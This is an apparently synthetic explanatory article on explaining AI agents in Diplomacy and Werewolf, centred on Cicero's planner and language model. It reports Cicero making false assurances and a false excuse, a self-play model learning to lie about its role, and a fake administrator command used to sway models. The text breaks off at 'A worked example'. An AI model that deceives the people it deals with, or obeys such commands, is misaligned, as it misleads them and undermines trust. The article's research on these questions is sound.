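# Explaining an AI's messages and moves in multiplayer games

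## Games in which players talk, and what it means to explain a message

In some multiplayer games, players talk between moves to offer alliances, make promises, accuse one another and lie, and this talk is a large part of the game. An AI agent for such a game has to choose its messages as well as its moves. Researchers have built such agents for the board game Diplomacy and for hidden-role games such as Werewolf and Avalon. Explaining an agent means saying why it sent a particular message or made a particular move. This is harder than explaining a chess move because the reasons a player gives are part of the game. For example, an agent that asks its neighbour for help may have chosen its stated reason because the neighbour would believe it.

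In mixed-motive games like these, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In chess, whatever helps one side hurts the other, so neither has any use for the other's advice. In Diplomacy, two players can both gain by working together against a third, but either can often gain more by betraying the other at the right moment.

### How Diplomacy works

Allan Calhamer designed Diplomacy in the 1950s. Seven players each run one of the Great Powers of Europe before the First World War: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary (Austria for short), Russia and Turkey. The board is a map of Europe divided into provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. A power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls, so a power that captures a centre can add a unit, and the power that lost it usually has to remove one. Whoever controls 18 centres wins. Chance plays no part after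 the draw for countries at the start.

Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players negotiate for half an hour before the first turn and fifteen minutes before each later one. They go off in twos and threes, say anything they like, and may write agreements down, but nothing they say or sign binds them. Then everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time, so nobody can see whether an ally has kept a promise before deciding whether to keep their own.

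Support gives players a reason to talk. All units are equally strong and a province holds only one of them, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. But a second unit that could itself move into the target province can support the attack, and two units beat one. The supporting unit gives up its own move that turn, and its order must name the exact move it supports, or the support has no effect. It can support another player's unit as well as one of its own side's. Since most powers start with only three units, they spend a lot of the negotiation asking neighbours for support. According to the rulebook, players need help to survive, but "a player must eventually stand alone" to win.

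Researchers use two versions of Diplomacy. Players negotiate freely in the full-press version, while in the no-press version they cannot send messages and can signal only through their moves. Supporting a neighbour's army without being asked, for example, is one way to propose an alliance.

### Games of hidden roles

In a social deduction game, players talk and vote to work out one another's hidden roles. The usual example is Werewolf, also known as Mafia. Each player secretly receives a role. The few werewolves know one another, while the villagers, who are the majority, know only their own roles. At night the werewolves choose someone to kill. By day the survivors argue about who the werewolves are and vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win if they remove every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they are at least as numerous as the villagers. In Avalon the hidden sides are good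 and evil, and players get evidence from missions. They propose a team for each mission, vote on it, and then learn whether the mission succeeded. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil but has to hint at it subtly, because evil players who have lost the missions can still win by identifying Merlin at the end.

The difference from Diplomacy matters to anyone checking what an agent says. Diplomacy players all see the same board, and only their intentions are secret. In Werewolf, some of the facts are secret too. The claim "I am a villager" is true or false from the start of the game, but the other players cannot see the speaker's role.

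### Three kinds of agent

The oldest of the three designs is a neural network that chooses moves but cannot send messages. Its core is a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the standard notation, given in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The agent often also has a value function, which estimates total future reward. V(s) is the estimate from state *s* if the agent follows its current policy, and Q(s, a) is the estimate if it first takes action *a* and then follows that policy. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays, receives reward (for example, for winning or holding centres), and adjusts to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In self-play, its opponents are copies of the agent.

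Diplomacy is a hard case for this method. A player late in the game can have up to 34 units with about 26 possible orders each, and *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible combinations in one turn as high as 10 to the power 64. According to the paper, the first deep-learning agent for the no-press game, DipNet, imitated human players. Later teams added reinforcement learning, and then equilibrium search, which looks for policies that no player would gain by abandoning alone. Such an agent can attack Italy but cannot explain why. A developer who inspects it finds a probability for each order and perhaps an estimate of the order's value. Building the agent on a language model does not by itself change this. DipLLM, a language model that Xu and colleagues trained further on Diplomacy, beat better-resourced rivals at the no-press game, but it outputs only orders.

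A second design joins a planner to a language model. In the best-known example, Cicero, which researchers at Meta presented in 2022, one part of the system plans moves and a language model then writes messages to fit the plan. With this design, one can at least compare a message with a recorded plan.

In the third design, a general-purpose language model plays the whole game, reasoning in text. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents*, contrast this design with older agents that choose actions directly from the game state. A language-model agent usually has a memory, a reasoning step in which it writes plans or criticizes its own ideas, and an interface that turns the result into legal moves. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets almost any such model play full-press Diplomacy without special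 training. The software describes the board in words, lists the legal orders, and keeps a private diary for each power, along with labels for its relations with the others, from enemy to ally. The models play adequately but make errors. In the benchmark, the game engine rejected between 6 and 14% of orders as invalid.

Developers can also train a language model further by reinforcement learning. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried the simplest reward, one point if the agent's side won and none if it lost. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 during training and then fell to about 0.38. When they instead rewarded a model for working out hidden teams from Avalon transcripts, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. The win-or-lose reward matters for explanation because it does not depend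 on whether the reasons an agent gives are its real ones.

### Austria's message to Italy

An invented example helps separate several questions. In autumn, a Russian army has entered Bohemia, next to Vienna. Austria has an army in Vienna and a fleet in Trieste. Italy has an army in Tyrolia, which borders both Bohemia and Venice. Venice is empty, and Italy's other units are far away near Tunis. Austria writes to Italy, asking it to support the Austrian army's move from Vienna into Bohemia "so that we both grow." Italy agrees. When the players reveal their orders, the Austrian army enters Bohemia with Italian support, and the Austrian fleet moves from Trieste into Venice, taking a supply centre from Italy.

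This won't surprise players of the game. Egan points out in the 1984 article *Of Don Juan* that Austria and Italy are the only powers with adjacent home supply centres, Trieste and Venice, so each must either trust the other or keep a unit at home on guard.

The published orders don't show what Austria was planning when it wrote. It may have already settled on Venice, it may have meant to stay friends and noticed the empty city only later, or it may have had no plan until it came to write orders. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, studied games between people and Cicero and kept three records apart for this reason: the moves a player had in mind before any talk, the moves the player's messages promised, and the final orders. They asked human players for the first. They count a commitment as broken when a promised move is missing from the final orders,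 and they note that this can happen through an honest mistake. Checking promised moves against orders can also miss deception. The invented Austria went to Bohemia as it said it would, so the check would find nothing wrong. Wongkamjan and colleagues mention that some top players deceive without ever saying anything untrue.

Austria probably expected Bohemia to be the smaller gain from its message. A unit that gives support cannot move, so by agreeing, Italy kept its own army in Tyrolia for the turn, when that army could have gone back to cover Venice. The message was effective, and this has little to do with whether it was honest. An experiment by Duffy and colleagues shows that messages can work whether or not they are honest. They set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by one prescribed method, with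 20 trials for each method. Lying and sincere apology both worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command won powers over about as often as the best of these methods and shifted their allegiance more than twice as far. The same small model, Mistral-Small, played all six targets, so the ranking may not hold for other models, let alone for people.

A claim is grounded if it agrees with the game state and with what the speaker saw and did. Austria's claim that a Russian army stood in Bohemia was grounded. The phrase "so that we both grow" was less well grounded, because Bohemia has no supply centre and taking it could not have given anybody a new unit that year. Italy could have seen this from the map. But the phrase is also a claim about Austria's purpose, which the map doesn't show. It was optimistic if Austria sincerely thought that driving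 Russia back would benefit both of them later, and a lie if Austria had already decided to move into Venice.

None of this identifies the process that produced the message. For a planner joined to a language model, that process includes the plan and whatever the language model added to it. For a general language model, it may include influences that the model's own account would never mention. Duffy and colleagues found that their models too often ordered units to hold still, so they rewrote the instructions in stages, ending with lines such as "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards." The share of hold orders from Mistral-Small fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. If a model playing Austria under those instructions said it attacked because Venice was empty, the reason would be sound but would leave out much of why the model was attacking at all. Training can also influence a model's play without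 appearing in its account. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single language model learned Werewolf by playing every role against itself. As training went on, it increasingly hid its identity as a werewolf by claiming plausible villager roles, and the werewolves' share of wins rose from about 55% to 72%. A model that learned to lie this way could do so without making a new decision to lie in each game.

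The last question is whether an explanation of the message would help anyone. A complete list of the arithmetic in the network playing Austria would be true but help no one. A sentence about pinned armies might be useful even if the agent had never represented the idea. Usefulness therefore has to be tested separately from truth, and the result depends on who is reading.

### Cause, justification, and two ways to judge an explanation

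The cause of Austria's message is whatever produced it, so if the cause had been different, Austria would have sent a different message or none. A justification is a reason why sending the message makes sense, whether or not that reason influenced the decision. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the decision, and plausible if the listener finds it convincing.

Suppose that the agent playing Austria had in fact decided to move to Venice, and chose the message because it would keep the Italian army in Tyrolia. Asked about it later, the agent might answer that a Russian army in Bohemia threatened Vienna and that one Austrian army could not remove it alone. This answer is true and gives a good reason to ask for support, which most people would accept, but it is unfaithful because it is not why the agent sent the message. This case is awkward because checking the answer against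 the board will not reveal the problem. When an agent composes such a justification for a decision it reached in some other way, it is usually called post-hoc rationalisation.

A faithful explanation can also leave most readers feeling that they still don't understand a move. For example, a printout might show that orders including the move to Venice scored 0.46, that the best alternative scored 0.39, and that the message raised the estimated chance of Italian support from 0.3 to 0.8 (the numbers are invented). If the agent really chose by those scores, the printout is faithful, though limited.

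Some explanations fail both tests but are still useful to the player who gives them. Wongkamjan and colleagues mention the player who breaks a commitment and then apologises for mistyping the order. In *The Game of Diplomacy*, a guide for human players, Sharp recommends a similar excuse for an Austria caught between Russia and Turkey. Austria orders support for a move that no unit is making, then tells Russia that it miswrote one word and Turkey that it miswrote another. Sharp expects neither to believe it, but neither can prove anything, and each still needs Austria against the other.

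Faithfulness also differs from honesty towards the other players. Suppose the agent playing Austria writes in its private diary that it will ask Italy for support so that Italy's army stays in Tyrolia, and then take Venice. If that plan is why the agent sent the message, the diary is faithful, and a developer who reads it learns the true reason for a message designed to mislead Italy.

(The word "post-hoc" has a milder use as well. In Saulières's survey a post-hoc explanation is simply one that somebody produces after training, for a policy that is hard to read. The alternative is an intrinsic explanation, where the policy is readable by design, for instance because it is a set of rules. A post-hoc explanation in this sense may be perfectly faithful.)

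We can test which explanation is faithful by changing the position and running the agent again. Reading the explanations more closely cannot settle it. For example, we could put an Italian army in Venice, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether Austria still asks for support into Bohemia. If Austria asks just as often, the empty city probably did not prompt the request. If the request disappears, the threat to Vienna cannot have been enough on its own. Saulières calls this kind of explanation counterfactual because it identifies what would have to change in the situation for the agent to act differently, and notes that such methods are under-represented in reinforcement learning research.

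Replaying part of a game to test a stated reason is practical. Duffy and colleagues built a tool that replays a single phase 30 to 120 times under altered conditions, using roughly an eightieth of the text that whole games would take. They used it to compare instructions and styles of persuasion, but it could serve this purpose too. The replays must be repeated because a language model may answer differently each time. The results still need careful interpretation. For example, an Italian army in Venice would fill a gap but also threaten Trieste, and Austria might change its message because of that threat.

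### Who is asking

Developers want an explanation so that they can repair or improve the agent, so they need a faithful one. A developer who believes the story about the threat to Vienna will look for faults in how the agent defends itself, when the behaviour came from how it values an undefended neighbour. Developers are well placed to get a faithful explanation because they can read the diary, inspect the scores and rerun the position.

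Someone learning the game wants to play better, and a sound justification can help them even if it wasn't the cause of the agent's move. For example, it is useful to learn that a unit giving support cannot go home to defend. But a reason that sounds good and is wrong about the game hurts a learner, such as the idea that taking Bohemia would have made Italy grow.

Other players also ask for explanations, and they do so during the game. Italy might ask Austria why it wants Bohemia before agreeing to the request. As an ally, Italy cares less about that one request than about how Austria generally behaves, especially whether it attacks neighbours who leave a centre open. An explanation of one choice is called local, and an explanation of the whole policy is called global. Any reply Austria gives is cheap talk, meaning a message that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and binds nobody.

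Russia, a rival, might ask the same question, and a faithful answer would reveal both the attack on Bohemia and the move to Venice in time for Russia to warn Italy. Austria therefore has good reason to refuse or to mislead, and a designer who wanted an agent to explain itself truthfully to every player would be asking it to play worse. Players also can't always tell who their allies are. Italy thought it was Austria's ally when it read the message, but Austria may already have been planning to betray it.

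## Messages generated from an explicit plan

Cicero's planner chooses a set of moves before its language model writes a message. If Cicero had been playing Austria, a developer could therefore have looked up whether it had already decided to move to Venice when it wrote to Italy. Cicero is an old system by now, and its language model has only 2.7 billion parameters, but it is still worth studying closely because people can read its plan separately from its messages.

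In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues call this set of moves the intent of the message. Formally, a message has intent *z* if *z* is the most likely set of actions for the sender and the recipient, in this turn and the next few, assuming no more messages follow. This is narrower than the usual meaning of intent, since it covers what Austria and Italy will do but not what Austria hopes to gain.

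### From the board to a message

Cicero starts by predicting what everyone will do. A model trained on human games uses the board and Cicero's conversations to assign a probability to each player's possible moves. On its own, this model is easy to fool. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a position in which it gave about 94% probability to England convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave the convoy to Belgium an 85% probability. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the model treated them as evidence of one.

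A planning algorithm called piKL corrects these predictions by assuming that players also care about their results. For each player *i*, it looks for the policy πᵢ that maximises

U(πᵢ) = u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here u is the player's expected score when the others follow their policies π₋ᵢ, τᵢ is the human-like policy from the first step, and D (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much πᵢ differs from τᵢ. The number λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. On each pass, the algorithm gives each action *a* a probability proportional to τᵢ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the average expected score of *a* so far, and then averages the resulting policy with those from earlier passes.

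In an invented example, suppose people in Italy's position would support Austria 20% of the time and hold 80% of the time, and supporting would raise Italy's expected score by 0.02. One pass puts the chance of support at about 23% if λ is 0.1 and about 65% if λ is 0.01. Nobody can say in advance how calculating a given opponent is, so Cicero samples λ from a range of values. It also runs the calculation separately for itself and each other player, because Italy cannot react to what Austria wrote privately to Russia. The expected scores come from a value function that Cicero learned in self-play, without any dialogue.

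Cicero then picks the orders that do best against these predictions as its own half of the intent. For the recipient's half, it picks the moves that are best for Cicero from those that the recipient is fairly likely to make and that a human might bring up at this point in the conversation. Italy's half is therefore closer to a proposal than to a forecast. The moves for later turns come from a model that imitates human players, which the team used instead of the planner to save time.

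The language model receives the intent along with the conversation and the board, and writes several candidate messages. Sixteen classifiers then screen these for nonsense, and together they rejected 53% of messages in Cicero's league games. Another filter drops a message if sending it would make Cicero's planned move look less likely. On a test set with only 20 messages that contradicted their intent, this filter caught 65% of them but also dropped 24% of the others.

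The last filter estimates how each of eight candidate messages would change the recipient's moves, and therefore Cicero's expected score. If the estimates differ enough, the filter removes the worst three and Cicero sends one of the rest at random. The team set the threshold so that this happens about 15% of the time. The filter is meant to stop Cicero from revealing an attack. If Cicero had been playing Austria and had chosen the move into Venice before writing to Italy, the intent would have listed that move next to the request for support. A developer could have read the move in the intent, even though the filter was meant to keep it out of the message.

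Cicero recomputes its intents every time it sends or receives a message, and when the turn ends it plays the latest one. (In fast games it sometimes reused an intent for several outgoing messages if no reply had come in.)

The plan explains less about why Cicero wrote to Italy at all. A separate model, which imitates the habits of human players, controls whether Cicero messages a given player, and it does not take the intent as input. The team partly made up for this by adding a rule that Cicero tries to write to a player whenever its initial plan for the turn has the two of them helping each other or attacking the same opponent.

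### Labelling human messages with intents

Training the language model to write from a plan required examples of messages paired with plans. The team had almost 13 million messages from about 40,000 online games, but no record of what the players planned. The players' eventual orders were a poor substitute, since a player might have lied in the message or changed plans after a later message.

Brown and colleagues therefore trained another model to predict orders from conversations, and used its predictions as labels. To keep lies from distorting the predictions, they trained this model on a "truthful" subset of the data. They estimated, for each turn, how likely it was that someone would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns that scored highest. To deal with changes of plan, they cut the conversation off at the message they wanted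 to label and added an invented ending in which each player told the other, "I've entered those orders." The label is a prediction of what the two players would do if their plans were final after that message.

The team tested the labels on 194 messages it had marked by hand. The label for "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", for example, had to include that move. A simple version of the labelling model got 77% right. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreement raised it to 93%, and using the truthful subset raised it to 97%.

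These figures measure how well a label matches the words of a message. The method is designed to ignore what the writer was thinking. If a human player promised to support Italy while planning to attack it, the correct label is the support. The language model therefore learned to write as if every message were sincere. Cicero's messages tend to be honest because, during play, the planner supplies the moves Cicero is about to make. Given a false plan, the same language model would presumably write false messages just as fluently.

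### How much the plan changes the message

To measure what the intents added, the team compared three versions of the language model in 126 game situations. One received only the conversation, another also received the state of the game, and the full version received the intent as well. Two expert players judged the unfiltered messages.

| What the model received | Consistent with the game state | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
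|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
| Conversation and game state | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
| Conversation, game state and intent | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

The plain language model had access to neither the board nor the plan, yet 76% of its messages were consistent with the plan. Many Diplomacy messages are probably too vague to contradict any plan. The gain from adding intents is clearer in the number of failures, which fell from 21 to 9 out of 126 messages. The experts didn't know which model had produced each message, but they had co-written the paper and had chosen the situations for being interesting.

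A message can agree with a plan without depending on it, so a better test is to change only the plan. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, this changed what Cicero wrote as England. Cicero asked France for support when the plan was to take Belgium with French help, and offered France support when the plan was to help France take Belgium.

The message to Russia was less revealing. Under two of the three plans, the model sent Russia the same message, asking whether it would mind an English army in Norway. One of those plans also included an aggressive move against Russia in the Barents Sea, which the model mentioned to Germany but not to Russia. Nothing in the message was false, but Russia could not have used it to tell the friendlier plan from the hostile one. The model had learned from human players, who rarely announce an attack to its target.

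### Reasons that are missing from the plan

The planner ranks moves by expected score, but it passes only the moves to the language model, not the scores. If the language model's message gives a reason for a move, the model has to generate that reason from the board, the conversation and what human players tend to say in such positions.

A diagram in the paper by Bakhtin and colleagues shows a message similar to the one from our invented Austria. Cicero, as Austria, asks Italy for support into Bohemia and adds, "I think we'd both be able to grow quickly." The orders shown in the intent are the move from Vienna to Bohemia and the Italian support from Tyrolia, with nothing about growth. The planner may have predicted gains for both countries, or for Austria at Italy's expense, and the language model could have written the same sentence in either case.

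Brown and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, writing that the model had "little ability to discuss counterfactuals or clearly explain the reasoning" behind complicated moves. They built one of the sixteen nonsense classifiers to address it. They collected openings such as "I moved to the English Channel because...", had a weaker language model complete them, and trained the classifier to tell these completions from reasons that people had written. It flagged 18.8% of messages in live games, the second-highest rate of the sixteen. However, the classifier learned to recognise reasons that sound human. Its input included the intent, so it could detect a reason that clashed with the planned moves, but not a sensible reason that had played no part in choosing them. In the terms used earlier, it made Cicero's explanations more plausible but not more faithful.

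The main paper lists "providing explanations for its actions" among what intents could not control. The team had considered richer intents, such as ones that set a message's tone or covered third parties' moves. These would have been harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose.

Meta claimed more for Cicero in its publicity. In the announcement *CICERO* (2022), it says of one conversation that the agent could tell another player "why they should cooperate." According to Vice, in *Meta's board gaming AI learned not to lie*, Meta went further in a video, claiming that Cicero apologises for aggressive moves and explains the tactical thinking behind them.

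Meta's project page has an example that looks like such an explanation. Italy asks Cicero, which is playing Austria, whether to attack Turkey or go west. Cicero recommends a "lepanto", in which Italy ships an army into Turkish territory, and says it is strong "especially since he committed so hard against Russia." Turkey had in fact moved towards Russia, and the advice is good. But the attack would have come in a later year, and Cicero's planner chose moves only for the current turn, so the advice about later turns must have come mostly from imitating people.

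On the same page, the company also says that the plan suited Cicero because it tied Italy into a partnership and would make an Italian attack on Austria less tempting. A good human player would think this way, but Bakhtin and colleagues state that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over the course of a game. The company's explanation therefore justifies the message but probably doesn't describe what caused it.

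Cicero did worse when people asked it to explain itself. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that players may ask an agent to explain its errors, "a challenging task that may lead to further mistakes." In a test game that Brown and colleagues reproduce, Cicero suggested that Italy move an army into Venice and later said it did not like the move. Italy objected that Cicero had suggested it, then added that the army would stay in Venice. Cicero replied that in that case they were "all good", without giving any explanation.

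*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes an answer that sounds much better. Cicero, as Austria, had broken a non-aggression agreement with Russia, and the human playing Russia asked why. Cicero said it had expected Russia to take some safe gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. This may be true, since the planner predicts what other players will do, and predicting a Russian attack could make attacking first score well. But the language model wrote its answer after the attack, from the conversation and the recent moves, with no access to the predictions that had led to it. A developer who had kept those predictions could check whether Cicero had expected Russia to attack, but the human playing Russia could not.

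### Promises that outlive the plan

Even a message that matches Cicero's plan may soon be out of date, because the next message from any player can change the plan. In one example from the main paper, Cicero is playing France and suggests to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero plans to withdraw its fleet and begin moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies with hostility, Cicero plans to attack. If England agrees but also asks Cicero to leave two valuable provinces open, Cicero plans to withdraw the fleet and keep its armies where they are.

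Earlier promises do have some weight. When Cicero chooses its final orders, it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 · log τ(a)

where u(a) is the expected score, on a scale where a complete win is worth 1, and τ(a) is the probability that a human player would choose *a* after the same conversation. People usually do what they have just said they would do, so a promise raises τ for the promised move. Suppose the promised move has a probability of 0.9 and a betrayal has a probability of 0.01 (again, invented numbers). The promise is then worth 0.003 × log(90), or about 0.0135. The average player's score is about 0.143, so Cicero would break its word for an expected gain equal to roughly a tenth of an average result.

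No step in the pipeline then requires Cicero to tell Italy that the plan has changed. To explain a broken promise, a developer would need to compare the intent behind the message with the intent Cicero finally played. If the intent behind the message already included the betrayal, the message was misleading when Cicero sent it. If only the final intent included it, Cicero changed its plan later and did not tell Italy.

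### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." Mike Lewis, a member of the team, made a stronger claim on Twitter, saying that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind," as Rock Paper Shotgun reported in *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*.

In a 2024 survey in *Patterns*, Park and colleagues examined transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that this was untrue. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would help defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because the plan with Germany came before the promise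 to England.

The sequence of the messages doesn't fully settle what the planner was doing. A promise to help if somebody invades is not an order for the current turn, so it may never have been part of an intent. The language model could have added it because human players often reassure their neighbours. We can't tell without the intents behind the messages to England. This possibility helps the team's defence only in a narrow sense, because England still received a false assurance from an agent that was arranging to attack it.

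Much of the disagreement is about what deception means. Park and colleagues count as deception any systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and they deliberately avoid asking whether an AI system has beliefs or goals. Lewis's claim is about intention, which for Cicero can only mean the plan. The planner does give the language model the moves Cicero intends to make, but Cicero can still backstab on purpose, since the planner will choose to attack an ally whenever the expected gain is large enough.

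Some of Cicero's false statements had no plan behind them. Park and colleagues, citing team member Emily Dinan, report that a technical failure once took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The excuse was quite believable but false, and no list of moves could explain it. According to the supplement by Brown and colleagues, the model learned this kind of talk from human players, who chat about their lives and internet connections, and the team blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to suppress it.

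To count how often Cicero broke its promises, Wongkamjan and colleagues had to recover the promised moves from ordinary chat. They used abstract meaning representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a diagram of who does what. Annotators marked up 8,878 utterances from Diplomacy games, about half of which mentioned no move. The researchers trained a parser on these annotations, and its score for agreement with human annotators rose from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100. The researchers then ran 24 games between people and copies of Cicero.

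By this measure, Cicero broke a promise to a human in 0.76% of its messages. People did so in 1.5% of their messages to one another and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero. These rates are rough, because the detector makes mistakes. In a sample of 4,792 messages that experts checked, it flagged 39. The experts accepted 20 of those and found 8 more that it had missed. The detector also checks only for specific moves, so it would probably miss a general promise of protection like the one to England. Still, the result fits "largely honest" better than Park and colleagues' description of Cicero as "an expert liar."

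The players, however, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They knew that bots were playing, and they were bad at spotting lies in general. Among 2,276 messages between humans, they correctly identified five lies.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a detector that uses Cicero's value estimates to flag likely deceptive proposals from other players.

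### Whether the messages won games

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. It finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%.

The team's own simulations don't support crediting Cicero's performance to the link between plan and message. Against six agents that imitated human play, Cicero scored 32.0% on average. With the intents and filters removed, it scored 35.5%, and with no messages at all, 13.7%. Talking clearly helped against these opponents, but the benefit came from how much Cicero talked. The imitators had learned that friendly players send a lot of messages, and removing the filters let more messages through. Brown and colleagues conclude that such opponents may be a poor way to test dialogue. Against six copies of Cicero,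 removing the intents made no real difference.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also took away parts of Cicero's communication, in 180 games in which it played all seven powers. In each game, three powers could send messages and four were silent. The three used ordinary language in a third of the games. In another third, only the content about moves got through, and in the rest, the software replaced each message with a random one from an old game. Neither kind of real communication did significantly better than random messages. The better of the two, moves only, added about 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

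These were games between copies of the same agent, which may have little need to talk. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games with people, but it was less persuasive than the human players. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a suggestion as persuasive if the player who received it made the move and had not already been planning to. They took Cicero's plans from the intents it had logged. People adopted 21.1% of the suggestions they got from other people and 10.9% of those from Cicero.

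Messages affected Cicero's own play. Brown and colleagues compared the orders it gave in league games with the orders it would have given before anyone had spoken that turn. After the turn's messages, an average of 2.6 supports per game between Cicero and another player matched a move the supported player actually made, up from about 2.1. The average for human players in the same games was 3.5.

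## Explaining a choice by its simulated consequences

Cicero's planner scored moves before choosing among them, but the people it talked to never saw the scores. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) builds explanations from such scores. The method simulates what is likely to follow a move or message and shows a person how well each player would do. The agent doesn't have to give reasons, so the method also works for agents that cannot talk.

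### Why methods for teams do not carry over

Most research on explaining several agents at once deals with teams. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain the behavior of simulated robots that put out fires and rescue people together, though each robot sees only the squares next to it. Their program runs the robots many times and records which robots finished which tasks, and in what order. It uses these records to explain when certain robots do a task, why they don't do it under given conditions, and what usually happens next. For example, an explanation might be that robots 2 and 4 can complete task C only after somebody finishes task A, and that task B "may" also have to come first. The program uses "may" when its records don't show whether B came before or after C.

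Applied to Diplomacy, this could show which powers tend to attack together, but not whether Italy gains or loses by helping Austria. That matters in Diplomacy, though it hardly matters in a team with a shared goal.

Other methods measure how much each agent contributes to its team, often with the Shapley value. Suppose one robot working alone earns 4 points, another earns 2, and together they earn 10. The first robot adds 4 points if it starts alone and 8 if it joins the other, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. The second robot's is 4. For *n* agents, the formula is

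φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent *i*, and v(S) is what that group earns together.

Orner and colleagues object that players in a mixed-motive game usually have no collective payoff, and that they may cooperate at one point and become adversaries later. The Diplomacy networks they used illustrate this. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, trained these networks by giving a reward of 1 to the winner or, if the game was drawn, dividing 1 point among the powers according to their supply centres. The seven rewards add up to 1 either way, so Austria cannot add to the total and can only change how it is divided. We could calculate Austria's contribution to a smaller group, such as Austria and Italy, but we would first have to decide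 that the two are a team. The Myerson value, a variant that accounts for which agents are connected, has the same problem.

### Three explanations from one simulation

Orner and colleagues therefore keep a separate number for each player. Let *s* be the current position and T the rules that turn a position and everybody's actions into the next position. R is the list of rewards for that turn, V is the list of the players' value functions, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. If player *i* takes action aⁱ and the others choose their actions a⁻ⁱ according to their policies, the expected utility is

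U(s, aⁱ) = E[ R + γ · V(T(s, (aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ))) ]

The result is a utility vector, a list with one entry for each player. There are far too many combinations of moves to calculate it exactly, so a program estimates it:

1. Start from position *s*.
2. Draw an action for every player from that player's policy. If the user wants an explanation of a particular action, use that action instead of the drawn one.
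3. Apply the rules to find the next position, and add any rewards, suitably discounted, to a running total for each player.
4. For each player, record the running total plus the discounted value of the new position.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the simulation reaches the chosen number of turns, then return to step 1 for the next simulation.

This produces a table with a column for each player. For a *strategy-based utility explanation*, the program fixes the action in question for the first turn and averages each column. If the raw values are hard to interpret, it rescales them using the average and spread from simulations with no fixed actions.

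The *probable-actions explanation* uses the same simulations to report what each of the other players did most often. Diplomacy players reveal their orders simultaneously, so the forecast for the current turn is the same whatever Austria does. The forecast can help a person see why one set of orders would work better than another, but it doesn't show how Austria's orders affect the other players. The program also picks each player's most common action separately, so the reported actions may rarely occur together.

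For the third explanation, *shared-interests correlation*, the program lets all the players choose freely. It then calculates the Pearson correlation between two players' columns *x* and *y*:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the columns. A correlation near 1 means the two players tend to do well in the same simulations, and a correlation near −1 means one player tends to do well when the other does badly. Orner and colleagues intended people to read the correlation alongside an explanation of the action, since harming a friend and harming an enemy have different diplomatic effects.

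People often want to know why an agent didn't do something else. A Diplomacy player might ask what would happen if the army in Paris went to a different province. Changing that order alone could ruin the plan, because other units may be supporting the original move. The program therefore samples complete sets of orders from the agent's policy, keeps those that include the change the player asked about, and looks for one that is similar to the original set and good for the player.

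Saulières calls a method model-agnostic if it treats the agent as a black box. Orner and colleagues applied theirs to a neural network in Diplomacy, to GPT-4 in a game of their own, and to a rule-based player in a simplified version of the board game Risk. But their program needs a policy for every player, so in a game against people it has to assume how they will play, and the explanation will be wrong if they play differently. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) also combines simulation with language models.

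### A worked example

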